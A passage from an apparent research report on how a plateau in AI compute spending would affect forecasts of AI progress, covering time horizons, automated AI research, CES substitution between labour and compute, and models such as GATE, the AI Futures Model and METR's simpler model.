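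The dates in the next table start from a 40-hour horizon in late 2026. A working month is 167 hours and a working year is 2,000. The plateau columns assume that compute growth slows immediately and that growth in ability slows with it, without delay.

| 50% horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Plateau, ratio of 2 | Plateau, ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | mid-2027 | early 2028 | late 2029 |
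| One year | mid-2028 | early 2031 | 2036 |

Even with an immediate plateau and the lower ratio, AI would reach a one-month horizon about four years before 2033, the date Whitfill and colleagues gave. But a plateau could delay a one-year horizon by eight years.

AI may have much further to go on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published for their internal research tasks. For the same models at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough, because Naam estimated the METR horizons from a general index of AI ability and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Still, METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can score, and METR finds that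 AI does worse on messier work.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If horizons on real work grew as fast as METR's, closing the gap would take 18 months at the current pace and about ten years on a long plateau at a ratio of 1. Such a plateau would also magnify the effect of small measurement errors. A 2.3-fold error in the horizon moves a forecast by about four months at the current pace and by two and a half years on the plateau.

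### The delay before progress slows

Whitfill and colleagues assume that ability responds to compute immediately, but acknowledge that real developers need time to use new chips and train models on them. Someone replying to *Slowdown After 2028*, apparently Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, guesses that the delay is two or three years and expects that, if compute growth slows greatly by 2029, progress will look clearly slower only around 2031 or 2032. Greenblatt gives the same estimate, with a question mark, in Redwood Research's post on AI trends.

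The reply gives two reasons. First, developers take a while to learn how to do much larger training runs, including how to build the infrastructure and where to find the data, so some of the benefit of new chips comes late. Second, researchers with a fixed stock of chips use up their good ideas only gradually. The reply's low-confidence guess is that if developers stopped adding both compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve.

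We can check that guess with the equation for algorithms. If experiment compute stops growing, algorithmic progress halves after 1 ÷ (λ × g) years, where g is the earlier growth rate of experiment compute. At 3.6-fold a year, g = ln 3.6 = 1.28. If λ is 1, progress halves in about nine months. A delay of two or three years requires λ to be between about 0.25 and 0.4, which would mean that doubling the number of experiments speeds up research by only 20–30%. Whitfill and colleagues say that algorithmic progress adjusts within months, which fits a higher λ. But the equation leaves out the reply's point that companies would learn to use their existing chips and staff better once they stopped expanding so fast.

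Compute keeps growing on a plateau, so the adjustment takes longer. If growth in experiment compute fell overnight from 3.6-fold to 1.4-fold, the pace of algorithmic progress would take 1.3 years to halve with λ at 1, and more than four years with λ at 0.3.

That delay applies only to algorithms. Growth in training compute contributes about half of horizon growth in the model, and a slowdown in it should show as soon as developers release models from the smaller training runs. Developers could postpone this by moving chips from experiments into training, but that would slow research. Suppose a developer raises training from 10% of its research compute to 50%. Training compute rises fivefold, which at first doubles the horizon (5^0.45 = 2.1). But experiment compute falls by 44%, and slower algorithmic progress eventually reduces the gain to 1.6-fold, which the developer can get only once.

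Many analysts expect spending to level off in 2028. If it does, and developers then move chips into training for a year or two, AI progress would clearly slow between about 2031 and 2033, by the reply's estimate.

### Longer reasoning and other substitutes

Some gains need little new training compute. The largest recent one has come from letting models reason at run time, writing out intermediate steps, sometimes at great length, before they answer or act. This uses inference compute instead of training compute.

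GPT-6 Astra's test results suggest how much reasoning adds. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model without a chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning that models normally produce. Its 50% horizon was probably about 15–40 minutes. With reasoning, in METR's tests, it was about a working week, or 60 to 160 times as long. At a γ of 0.45, a developer would need roughly 8,000 times as much training compute to get a 60-fold gain from training alone.

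That comparison overstates the benefit of reasoning, because the two tests used different tasks. The set without written reasoning included many puzzles, and Astra scored close to the highest level that set could measure. Today's horizons also already include most of the gain, so during a plateau reasoning would add to them only if it increased further.

Astra's result without reasoning also shows how much the underlying model has improved. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that horizons without reasoning could pass seven minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra probably reached that range in 2026. Reasoning builds on what a model can do in each step, and that ability still depends on training.

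Reinforcement learning, which teaches models to reason at length, may have limits of its own. *Slowdown After 2028* cites an experiment in which models trained this way did better than their original versions when each had one attempt at a problem, but the original versions caught up when each had between eight and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark. This suggested that the training mostly made models more reliable at things they could already do. The rise in horizons from two hours for o3 to about 40 hours for Astra makes a low limit less likely, although developers also used more training compute in that time.

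Running a model many times can also turn inference compute into ability, but only on some tasks. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help mainly with the mixed third, and only if someone could tell which answer was right.

Besides buying chips, developers can pay people to build practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and those tasks stay useful for later models. Redwood Research notes that this kind of data can accumulate with investment, much as compute does, but that human labour could become the bottleneck. Better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work, had added very little to general software engineering by May 2025.

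All run-time methods share a stock of chips with training and customer use. With flat spending, that stock grows about tenfold in five years, so the average task could get ten times as much reasoning if usage stayed the same, but no more than before if usage also grew tenfold. A developer could still concentrate its chips on a few valuable problems, such as its own research, and give each one thousands of times the usual amount. The best results AI can produce at any price could therefore keep improving for some time after progress in the models most people use had slowed.

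## Whether automated AI research could keep progress fast

AI systems already do part of the research that improves AI. If they could do enough of it, progress might stay fast after compute growth slowed, because the extra labour would make up for experiments that developers lacked the compute to run. How much this would help depends on how far labour can replace compute in research, which nobody has measured well. Studies from 2026 suggest that AI is speeding up research at some developers, but probably not enough to keep progress accelerating without more chips or staff.

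### What a thousandfold increase in labour buys

Researchers come up with ideas and write the code to test them, and experiment compute runs the tests. Economists often describe two inputs that depend on each other like this with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, human or AI. All three are scaled to equal 1 today. α is the weight of compute, and ρ measures how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is zero or higher, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If ρ is negative, the pace has a ceiling of K × α^(1/ρ), no matter how many researchers a company adds.

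The table shows the pace of progress, relative to today's, when compute stays fixed and α is 0.5.

| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 266× | none |
| 0 | 32× | none |
| −0.1 | 18× | 1,024× |
| −0.2 | 10× | 32× |
| −0.4 | 4.9× | 5.7× |
| −1 | 2.0× | 2× |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, reports estimates from −1.2 to −0.15 for other parts of the economy. Epoch AI used −0.4, an estimate for American manufacturing, to argue that an acceleration driven by software alone would soon fade.

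The ceiling also depends on α, the weight of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. A company that divides its budget well spends on each input in proportion to what it contributes, so if the same split holds for research, α is about two-thirds. The ceiling then falls to 2.8 when ρ is −0.4 and to 7.6 when ρ is −0.2.

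### A one-time gain or growth that sustains itself

Even a tenfold gain in speed could be temporary. If a company adds a fixed number of automated researchers, they use up the easy ideas sooner, and algorithmic progress then slows again unless labour or compute keeps growing. In a software intelligence explosion, each algorithmic improvement would improve the automated researchers enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues from historical data that this could happen once AI automates AI research.

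Cunningham and colleagues work out when progress in algorithms would accelerate without any growth in staff or compute. It requires that

return to research × gain in research from better AI × gain in AI from better algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. The index rises about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows 2.7-fold, so the product exceeds 1 if each extra point makes AI research more than about 15% more productive (1 ÷ 6.5). From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared, which gives a product of about 0.6.

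A product below 1 can still make progress much faster. In this model, effective compute would eventually grow 1 ÷ (1 − 0.585) = 2.4 times as fast as it would if AI did no research, given the same growth in staff and compute. That could explain part of the recent rise in the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth, from about 1 to about 2, although the expansion of reinforcement learning could also explain it. But if growth in staff and compute halved, growth in effective compute would also halve, so a plateau would slow progress by the same proportion as it would without AI research, though from a higher starting speed.

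The 9% figure is rough, and Cunningham and colleagues find ample evidence that it has been rising. They do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Such an acceleration could also stop early, in what they call a growth spurt. Suppose two processes each account for half of a model's compute and AI can improve only one. Even if AI eliminated all the compute that process needs, the total would only halve. Some improvements also have limits. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can get at most twice as fast.

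In another feedback loop in their model, better AI earns more money, which pays for more compute. This loop is weak when spending plateaus, so an acceleration would have to come almost entirely from software.

### Davidson's case against the bottleneck

Davidson thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. The most important reason is that developers can choose among several routes to better AI. They could learn from smaller experiments, design better ones, improve the software around a model or use a model to generate training data. AI researchers could concentrate on whichever route needed the least compute, so compute would hold back progress only if it held back every route.

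Davidson also finds the ceilings in the table implausibly low. At a ρ of −0.4, even trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make algorithms improve six times as fast as today. Davidson considers any ceiling below 10 implausible, based on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour. This is a judgement about a situation nobody has seen, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low ceiling.

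A further argument is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. For a decade, training runs grew faster than the world's compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Algorithmic progress did not slow, which is evidence against the objection that only experiments of that size matter. On a long plateau, the number of such experiments the world could run would stop falling, since training runs would eventually grow only as fast as the chip stock.

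Economic estimates of ρ describe the effect of adding workers, but automated researchers could also become smarter and faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would speed up sixfold if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Companies can also reorganise around abundant labour, which may be why long-run estimates of ρ tend to be closer to zero. Davidson thinks fast AI systems could reorganise in days or weeks.

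The estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, so Davidson concludes that they provide little evidence about a thousandfold increase. That weakens the case for a low ceiling, but it doesn't support a ρ near zero.

Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. On this view, bottlenecks would matter little at first, because values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labour has grown enormously. The formula supports this only for fairly small increases in labour. Ten times the labour raises the pace 2.8-fold when ρ is −0.2 and 3.2-fold when it is 0, but with 1,000 times the labour, the pace is three times as fast at 0 as at −0.2.

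### What experiments could settle

In their Epoch AI essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that both sides of the debate rely on weak data. Historical estimates of the return to research in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models are so uncertain that they could be above or below 1. Counting papers in one field misses ideas that came from another, and counting one company's staff and chips misses the university research it used. They find some evidence that returns are high enough for an explosion, but consider this evidence very uncertain.

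In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure substitution directly by fitting two versions of the CES function to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Both researchers later co-authored Cunningham's paper, which describes the findings as inconclusive.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. This would be expensive with people, but cheaper with AI agents. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

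Small changes in labour, however, would do little to help estimate ρ. With α at 0.5, doubling labour raises the pace 1.41-fold if ρ is 0 and 1.38-fold if ρ is −0.4, a difference too small for any manager to judge. A hundredfold increase in labour raises the pace 10-fold in the first case and 3.9-fold in the second, but only AI agents make a test on that scale practical.

### Limits to working in parallel

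More researchers help only if they can do different useful things at the same time, since two teams that discover the same algorithm have produced only one discovery. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a July report for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) argues that standard growth models ignore this limit. These models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are.

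Part of the limit is that some steps in a training run need the results of earlier steps. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each experiment. The rest of the limit comes from coordination, since a million AI researchers would have to avoid duplicating work, learn from each other's results and combine what they found. Copies of one model also tend to share the same blind spots.

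Trammell uses the term parallelization technology for the tools that let more researchers work productively at once, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. The outcome depends on how quickly these tools improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as research inputs grow, the limit has no effect, and the usual argument for an explosion holds.
- If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
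- If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but does not make it keep rising.

Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones, because every copy starts with the same knowledge and can share code and results immediately. Trammell expects the number that can work together to make one large jump, then rise only as coordination tools improve. This limit is separate from the shortage of compute, so it could slow research even if Davidson is right about ρ.

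The report does not estimate how soon the limit would matter. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. The period is fixed because in a longer test the remaining ideas would also get harder to find.

### Measurements from 2026

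METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

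METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But experiment compute might explain a lot of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Allowing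 for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. This is the CES function with ρ at zero. Doubling both inputs doubles the pace, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 1.46. If compute were fixed, a company would need 3.5 times as much labour to double the pace.

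Estimates of the gain in labour mostly fall below that:

- In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026.
- Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents alone more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, because its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Others at METR disagree with the analysis.
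- Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold gain, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that AI helped as much as having everyone work four times as fast.

By Greenblatt's formula, a two- to fourfold gain in labour would make research 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast if compute stayed fixed.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference systems. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the overall rate could understate progress if they now give agents harder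 work.

Completing more tasks does not speed up research by the same amount. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) warned that other bottlenecks would probably make overall progress slower than its measures of coding and experiments suggested. People still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

### Research on a plateau

METR and OpenAI made these measurements while compute was growing fast. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year, so its AI researchers had more and more chips for their experiments. The results cannot show how much AI would speed up research if experiment compute grew only 1.4-fold a year.

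The CES function gives a rough estimate of how much labour a developer would need to keep research going at the boom's pace. If the developer's experiment compute grows as fast as the world's chip stock, then after five years of flat spending it would have about an eighth of the compute it would have had after five more years of boom. The table shows how much more labour it would need than in the boom, calculated with Greenblatt's weights for the boom's fifth year.

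| ρ | Labour needed, compared with the boom |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 times as much |
| −0.2 | 14 times as much |
| −0.4 | no amount is enough |

If ρ is −0.4, even unlimited labour would fall slightly short, reaching 96% of the boom's pace.

Automated AI researchers also run on chips. With the same share of compute and equally efficient models, a developer on the plateau could run only about an eighth as many of them as during the boom. The developer could make up the difference with smarter or more efficient AI researchers, or by giving them a larger share of its chips.

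In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The share cannot keep growing at that rate, and chips that are running AI researchers are not available for experiments.

A plateau would eventually show how far labour can replace compute. In its first years, however, gains from reallocating chips or from better coordination among AI researchers could hide a slowdown. Steady early progress would therefore be weak evidence that automated AI research could keep progress fast for long.

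## How the main forecasting models treat slow investment growth

None of the main models used to forecast AI progress predicts that compute spending will level off. Most take compute growth as an input, so a user can enter a plateau and see what follows, but the result doesn't show whether a plateau is likely. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates investment, but it finds that the world should be spending far more than it does. The AI Futures Model, the most detailed of the group, already assumes that compute growth slows from about 2030. If compute stops growing altogether, the model predicts fully automated coding one or nine years later, depending on when growth stops.

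### Two early models

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain, then worked out when a developer could afford it. Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years from $1 billion in 2025 until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP, and would then grow only as fast as GDP. The forecast therefore included a plateau only as an assumed ceiling on spending. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a post by the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, gives 2050 as Cotra's median date for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution.

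Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in 2023, estimates how long AI would take to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. Davidson's best guess was that automating all of them would require 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20%. The model's median estimate is three years, because investment rises and AI speeds up research along the way.

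Davidson estimated that effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year, with higher spending contributing a factor of 3.2, cheaper chips 1.3 and better algorithms 2.5. At that pace, a 10,000-fold increase would take four years. If spending stayed flat while chips and algorithms kept improving at the same rates, it would take eight.

With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can, would arrive in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected. With newer data, the same model gives median dates for AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

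### Why GATE skips the middle

GATE treats the world economy as if a single planner ran it. The planner divides output among consumption, chips, research on hardware and software, and other capital to maximize the value of consumption over time. More investment increases effective compute, which automates more tasks, raises output and leaves more to invest.

Epoch AI reports that in GATE's simulations, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion. That is nearly a quarter of world output and about 25 times what Goldman Sachs expects the world to invest in AI in 2026.

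The figure is so large because full automation is worth so much in the model. Suppose automation would double world output from $110 trillion a year. Automating a year sooner would then be worth $110 trillion, more than four years of investment at GATE's rate. A planner who expects this has no reason to hold spending at $1 trillion for a decade. If AI could never automate much work, the planner would invest far less. Spending a moderate amount for years makes sense mainly for investors who don't know how much work AI will be able to automate, or who can't raise enough money to act on their beliefs.

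GATE includes some limits on compute growth. Supply-chain constraints make compute cost more per unit when the economy builds a lot of it at once, chips wear out quickly, and the heat they give off limits how much computing the planet can support. A user can slow growth further by tightening the supply-chain constraints, taxing hardware or capping the size of training runs. The model then shows the effects of a slowdown, but the user has to assume its cause.

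In an optional setting, the planner is uncertain which curve links training compute to the share of tasks AI can automate. It gives each of several possible curves a probability and picks the investment plan with the best average result. Each larger training run rules out the curves that don't match its results, and the planner revises the plan. *GATE* expects this uncertainty to lower or delay investment. The setting resembles the argument that investors wait for one generation of AI to succeed before they fund the next, and it could in principle produce several years of moderate spending.

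Even with this setting, GATE has no lenders, interest rates or competing companies, so it can't represent a credit squeeze that stops neoclouds from building while hyperscalers continue, or a panic that turns a slowdown into a collapse. Competition could also push spending above the level a planner would choose.

Epoch AI's researchers read the $25 trillion as a sign that the world may be underinvesting in AI. They accept that GATE misses some economic dynamics, but worry that adding bottlenecks until its results look moderate would amount to choosing the answer in advance. With median settings, GATE predicts AGI in 2034. That prediction assumes investment on a scale nobody has attempted, so the model would presumably give a later date at actual spending levels.

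### Continuing the trend to 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* examines what would happen if AI development kept growing at its current pace until 2030, so it does not model a slowdown in spending. It estimates the compute, money, data, hardware and energy this growth would require, and extrapolates benchmark results in software engineering, mathematics, biology and weather forecasting. The forecast depends on the spending looking worthwhile and on there being enough data and power. These conditions are demanding. On the boom path in the first section, hyperscalers alone would spend about $6.5 trillion in 2030.

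The trend could also break once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's compute. For them to keep their pace after that, the worldwide buildout would have to accelerate from a base of nearly $1 trillion a year, which Epoch AI thinks would require "dramatic economic changes".

### Inputs to the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model simulates software research at the leading AI company. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

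The model works as a loop:

1. Training compute and better algorithms together give effective compute.
2. Effective compute determines how much coding AI can do and how good its research taste is, meaning its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.
3. Coding labour and experiment compute combine in a CES function like the one in the previous section, with ρ at about −0.15. Multiplying the result by research taste gives research effort.
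4. Research effort improves the algorithms, with diminishing returns.

The model's loop does not include money. The user enters the leading company's compute and staff for each future year, and growth slows in the default series. The model's developers say limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy could cause this slowdown. They estimate that experiment compute is growing about threefold a year and expect this to fall to about twofold by 2030, while staff growth falls from twofold to 1.5-fold.

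METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) approximates the AI Futures compute series after 2030 with growth that starts at twofold a year and falls linearly to 1.25-fold by 2058. This is close to some versions of a plateau. Compute would grow about 28-fold in the first five years. In the earlier chip-stock model, it grows 9.9-fold if spending is flat, 23-fold if spending rises by a fixed amount each year, and 76-fold if the boom continues. The comparison is loose because the AI Futures series describes one developer, whose share of the world's compute can grow, while the chip-stock model describes the whole world.

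If price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, the series is consistent with the developer's spending rising by roughly 40% in 2030 and 25% in 2040, and no longer rising from around 2052. The default forecast therefore already includes subexponential spending growth.

Slower growth in later years also widens the forecast's range. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, put the 10th percentile for the arrival of the Automated Coder at mid-2027, the median at mid-2032 and the 90th percentile at 2085. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project attributes the long tail partly to slower growth in compute and staff in later years. If the Automated Coder doesn't arrive while growth is fast, each later step towards it takes longer.

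### A year's delay, or nine

The project's previous model, made for *AI 2027*, assumed faster growth. Dean's compute forecast for that scenario projected that the leading company's costs would rise about threefold a year through 2027. With median settings, the previous model forecast that a superhuman coder would arrive in January 2027, while the new one forecasts December 2031.

Slower growth in compute and staff accounts for about one of those five years. Smaller gains from AI-assisted research account for two, while revised settings and the addition of experiment compute account for about one each. The one-year figure comes from comparing two growth assumptions that are both well above a plateau, so a plateau could cause a longer delay.

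One of the model's developers ran a harsher test, in which training and experiment compute stop growing. The runs use the settings of another developer, Daniel Kokotajlo. Superintelligence here means AI that is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional.

| Compute stops growing | Automated Coder | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
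| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | well over 5 years |

An early stop causes a much longer delay because its effects build up. The company keeps its existing chips, so research at first continues as before. But in each later year, the company has less compute than it would have had.

The developer explains the nine-year delay with the following calculation. Tenfold more experiment compute produces about 2.5 times as much research effort, while a hundredfold increase in coding staff produces two or three times as much. At the expected growth rates, experiment compute therefore supplies about 70% of the yearly growth in research effort. If compute stops growing, algorithmic progress gradually falls to 30% of its normal pace, averaging about half over the first 12 years. Training compute, which supplies roughly the other half of AI progress, stops contributing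 at once. AI then improves at about a quarter of its normal speed over those 12 years, so the last three years of progress before the Automated Coder take 12 years instead.

A spending plateau would be milder, because compute would keep growing. If compute grew 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, the same arithmetic puts algorithmic progress at about 60% of its normal pace in the long run, and overall progress at about half. Whitfill and colleagues get a similar result from a model that slows progress in proportion to compute.

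Some readers doubted that the forecast should depend on compute growth at all. One argued that until AI greatly speeds up research or investment stops, a straight-line trend over time predicts better than a model that adjusts for slower investment. In that reader's data, time predicted the progress of computer chips up to 2010 slightly better than cumulative investment did.

Kokotajlo replied that if a huge change in investment would break the trend, a moderate one should bend it. Another reader cited a 2013 comparison of 62 technologies by Nagy and colleagues, in which cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than time did. The two predictors are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially, which makes cumulative production and time rise together. Data from past booms can't show what happens when investment growth halves, and a plateau would be one of the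 few good tests.

### When takeoff waits for more chips

After the Automated Coder milestone, the model's simulations vary widely. In some, AI goes from being able to fully automate AI research to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration dies out, and AI reaches superintelligence only after more compute becomes available.

The difference depends largely on research taste. Experiments still need chips, so even unlimited coding labour would raise research effort at most about 15-fold with the default settings. Plausible values for this kind of limit range from 2-fold to about 200-fold. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, and in 38% of simulations it improves fast enough that each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the last, even with fixed compute.

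If taste is the only thing improving, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last under median settings. If the first doubling took a year, the first five would take more than seven years in total. Growing compute would shorten these times, so slower compute growth matters most in the simulations where software alone isn't enough.

The developers found a direct example of this while answering a question from Thomas Kwa of METR. They changed one setting so that the Automated Coder arrived around the start of 2040, and superintelligence followed four years and two months later. Changing a different setting to give the same arrival date produced the same gap. They said a late takeoff is slow because compute is growing more slowly by 2040, but added that the settings may also affect takeoff in other ways.

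Kokotajlo isn't sure the model is right about this, because if the Automated Coder arrives late, a vast number of chips will have accumulated by then and takeoff might be extremely fast. A plateau would have both effects, since the world would have about ten times as much compute after five years but would be adding to it more slowly. Which effect is stronger depends on whether a new AI researcher can make much better use of existing chips.

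The model also leaves out AI's effect on chip design and manufacturing. Brendan Halstead, another developer, thinks that including it would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. This effect could also improve price-performance, which is the main source of compute growth when spending plateaus.

### The 2026 updates

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. None of the reasons given involved spending. Newer models had kept to the fast trend in METR's time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

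A mid-2026 update from the AI Futures Project moved the dates slightly earlier again and added two new ways to estimate how capable an Automated Coder must be. One uses AI company revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 and assumed that the gain (uplift minus one) doubles every five months until uplift reaches 20. Going from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028.

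This shortcut does not include compute, so a plateau cannot change its forecast. The full model adjusts for compute, but the project had not revised its compute series since December 2025. Halstead noted that expectations for capex had risen since then. The project found it somewhat encouraging that the three methods gave similar dates, but all three use the same compute series, so their agreement does not show that the series is accurate.

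The update also clarified that the forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government action to slow it. A plateau caused by cautious lenders doesn't fit that assumption well, because more compute would be technically possible but nobody would have paid for it. The model now explicitly simulates the leading company's training run, partly to predict the effect of policies that reduce compute. Forecasters could use the same simulation to study the effect of a plateau.

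The earlier the Automated Coder is forecast to arrive, the less a plateau would affect its arrival. A slowdown in 2028 would come too late to change Kokotajlo's mid-2028 median much, but could still delay Lifland's. In both cases it would mostly affect the period after the Automated Coder, when takeoff lasts at least three times as long in the runs without compute growth.

### A plateau in METR's simpler model

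Kwa, who wrote METR's note, found the AI Futures Model too complex and too sensitive to how time horizons grow. Changing one setting, for whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's version has eight parameters instead of 33 and drops time horizons. Its central equation is

dS/dt = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

Here S is the efficiency of algorithms, L is human staff, C is compute and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so the equation divides L by 1 − f. The exponents α and ζ measure the returns to labour and compute, and β measures how much harder improvements become. As effective compute (C × S) grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches but never reaches 100%. METR's median date for 99% automation is in the second half of 2032.

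The equations are simple enough to run with a plateau in compute spending. The table uses the middle of METR's range for each parameter and keeps METR's assumption that staff double every year until 2029 and then grow 10% a year. In the last row, compute follows METR's series through 2027, then grows as fast as the world's chip stock would under flat spending.

| Compute growth | Date of 99% automation |
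|---|---|
| 2.6-fold a year throughout | early 2032 |
| METR's assumption, slowing from 2030 | mid-2032 |
| Flat spending from 2028 | mid-2035 |

The slowdown that METR assumes causes a delay of about half a year, and flat spending from 2028 adds three more years. The delay could be longer, since a developer with a flat budget would probably also stop doubling its staff. It could be shorter if the developer kept gaining share of the world's compute.

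A three-year delay is small compared with the uncertainty in the other parameters. METR found that the date depends most on how quickly research gets harder and how much extra ability it takes to automate more tasks. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. A spending plateau would be only part of the stall Kwa describes, in which compute and staff growth slow around 2030, nobody finds a better design for AI systems, and developers run out of new things to spend resources on.

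### Expert forecasts

Surveys and prediction markets give a wider range of dates than the models, but they usually do not ask about spending. The AI Futures post cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median answer was 2047 for when machines would outperform people at every task, and 2116 for when every occupation would be automated. The two questions describe much the same ability, so most of the 69-year gap came from the wording. The post also cites an aggregate of prediction markets that gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

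A late date alone is poor evidence that a forecaster expects spending to level off. A forecaster who expects spending to keep growing rapidly might also give a late date, if they think the last tasks will be hard to automate.

### Which models can represent a plateau

| Model | Source of spending or compute | Why its growth slows | Plateau or collapse | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
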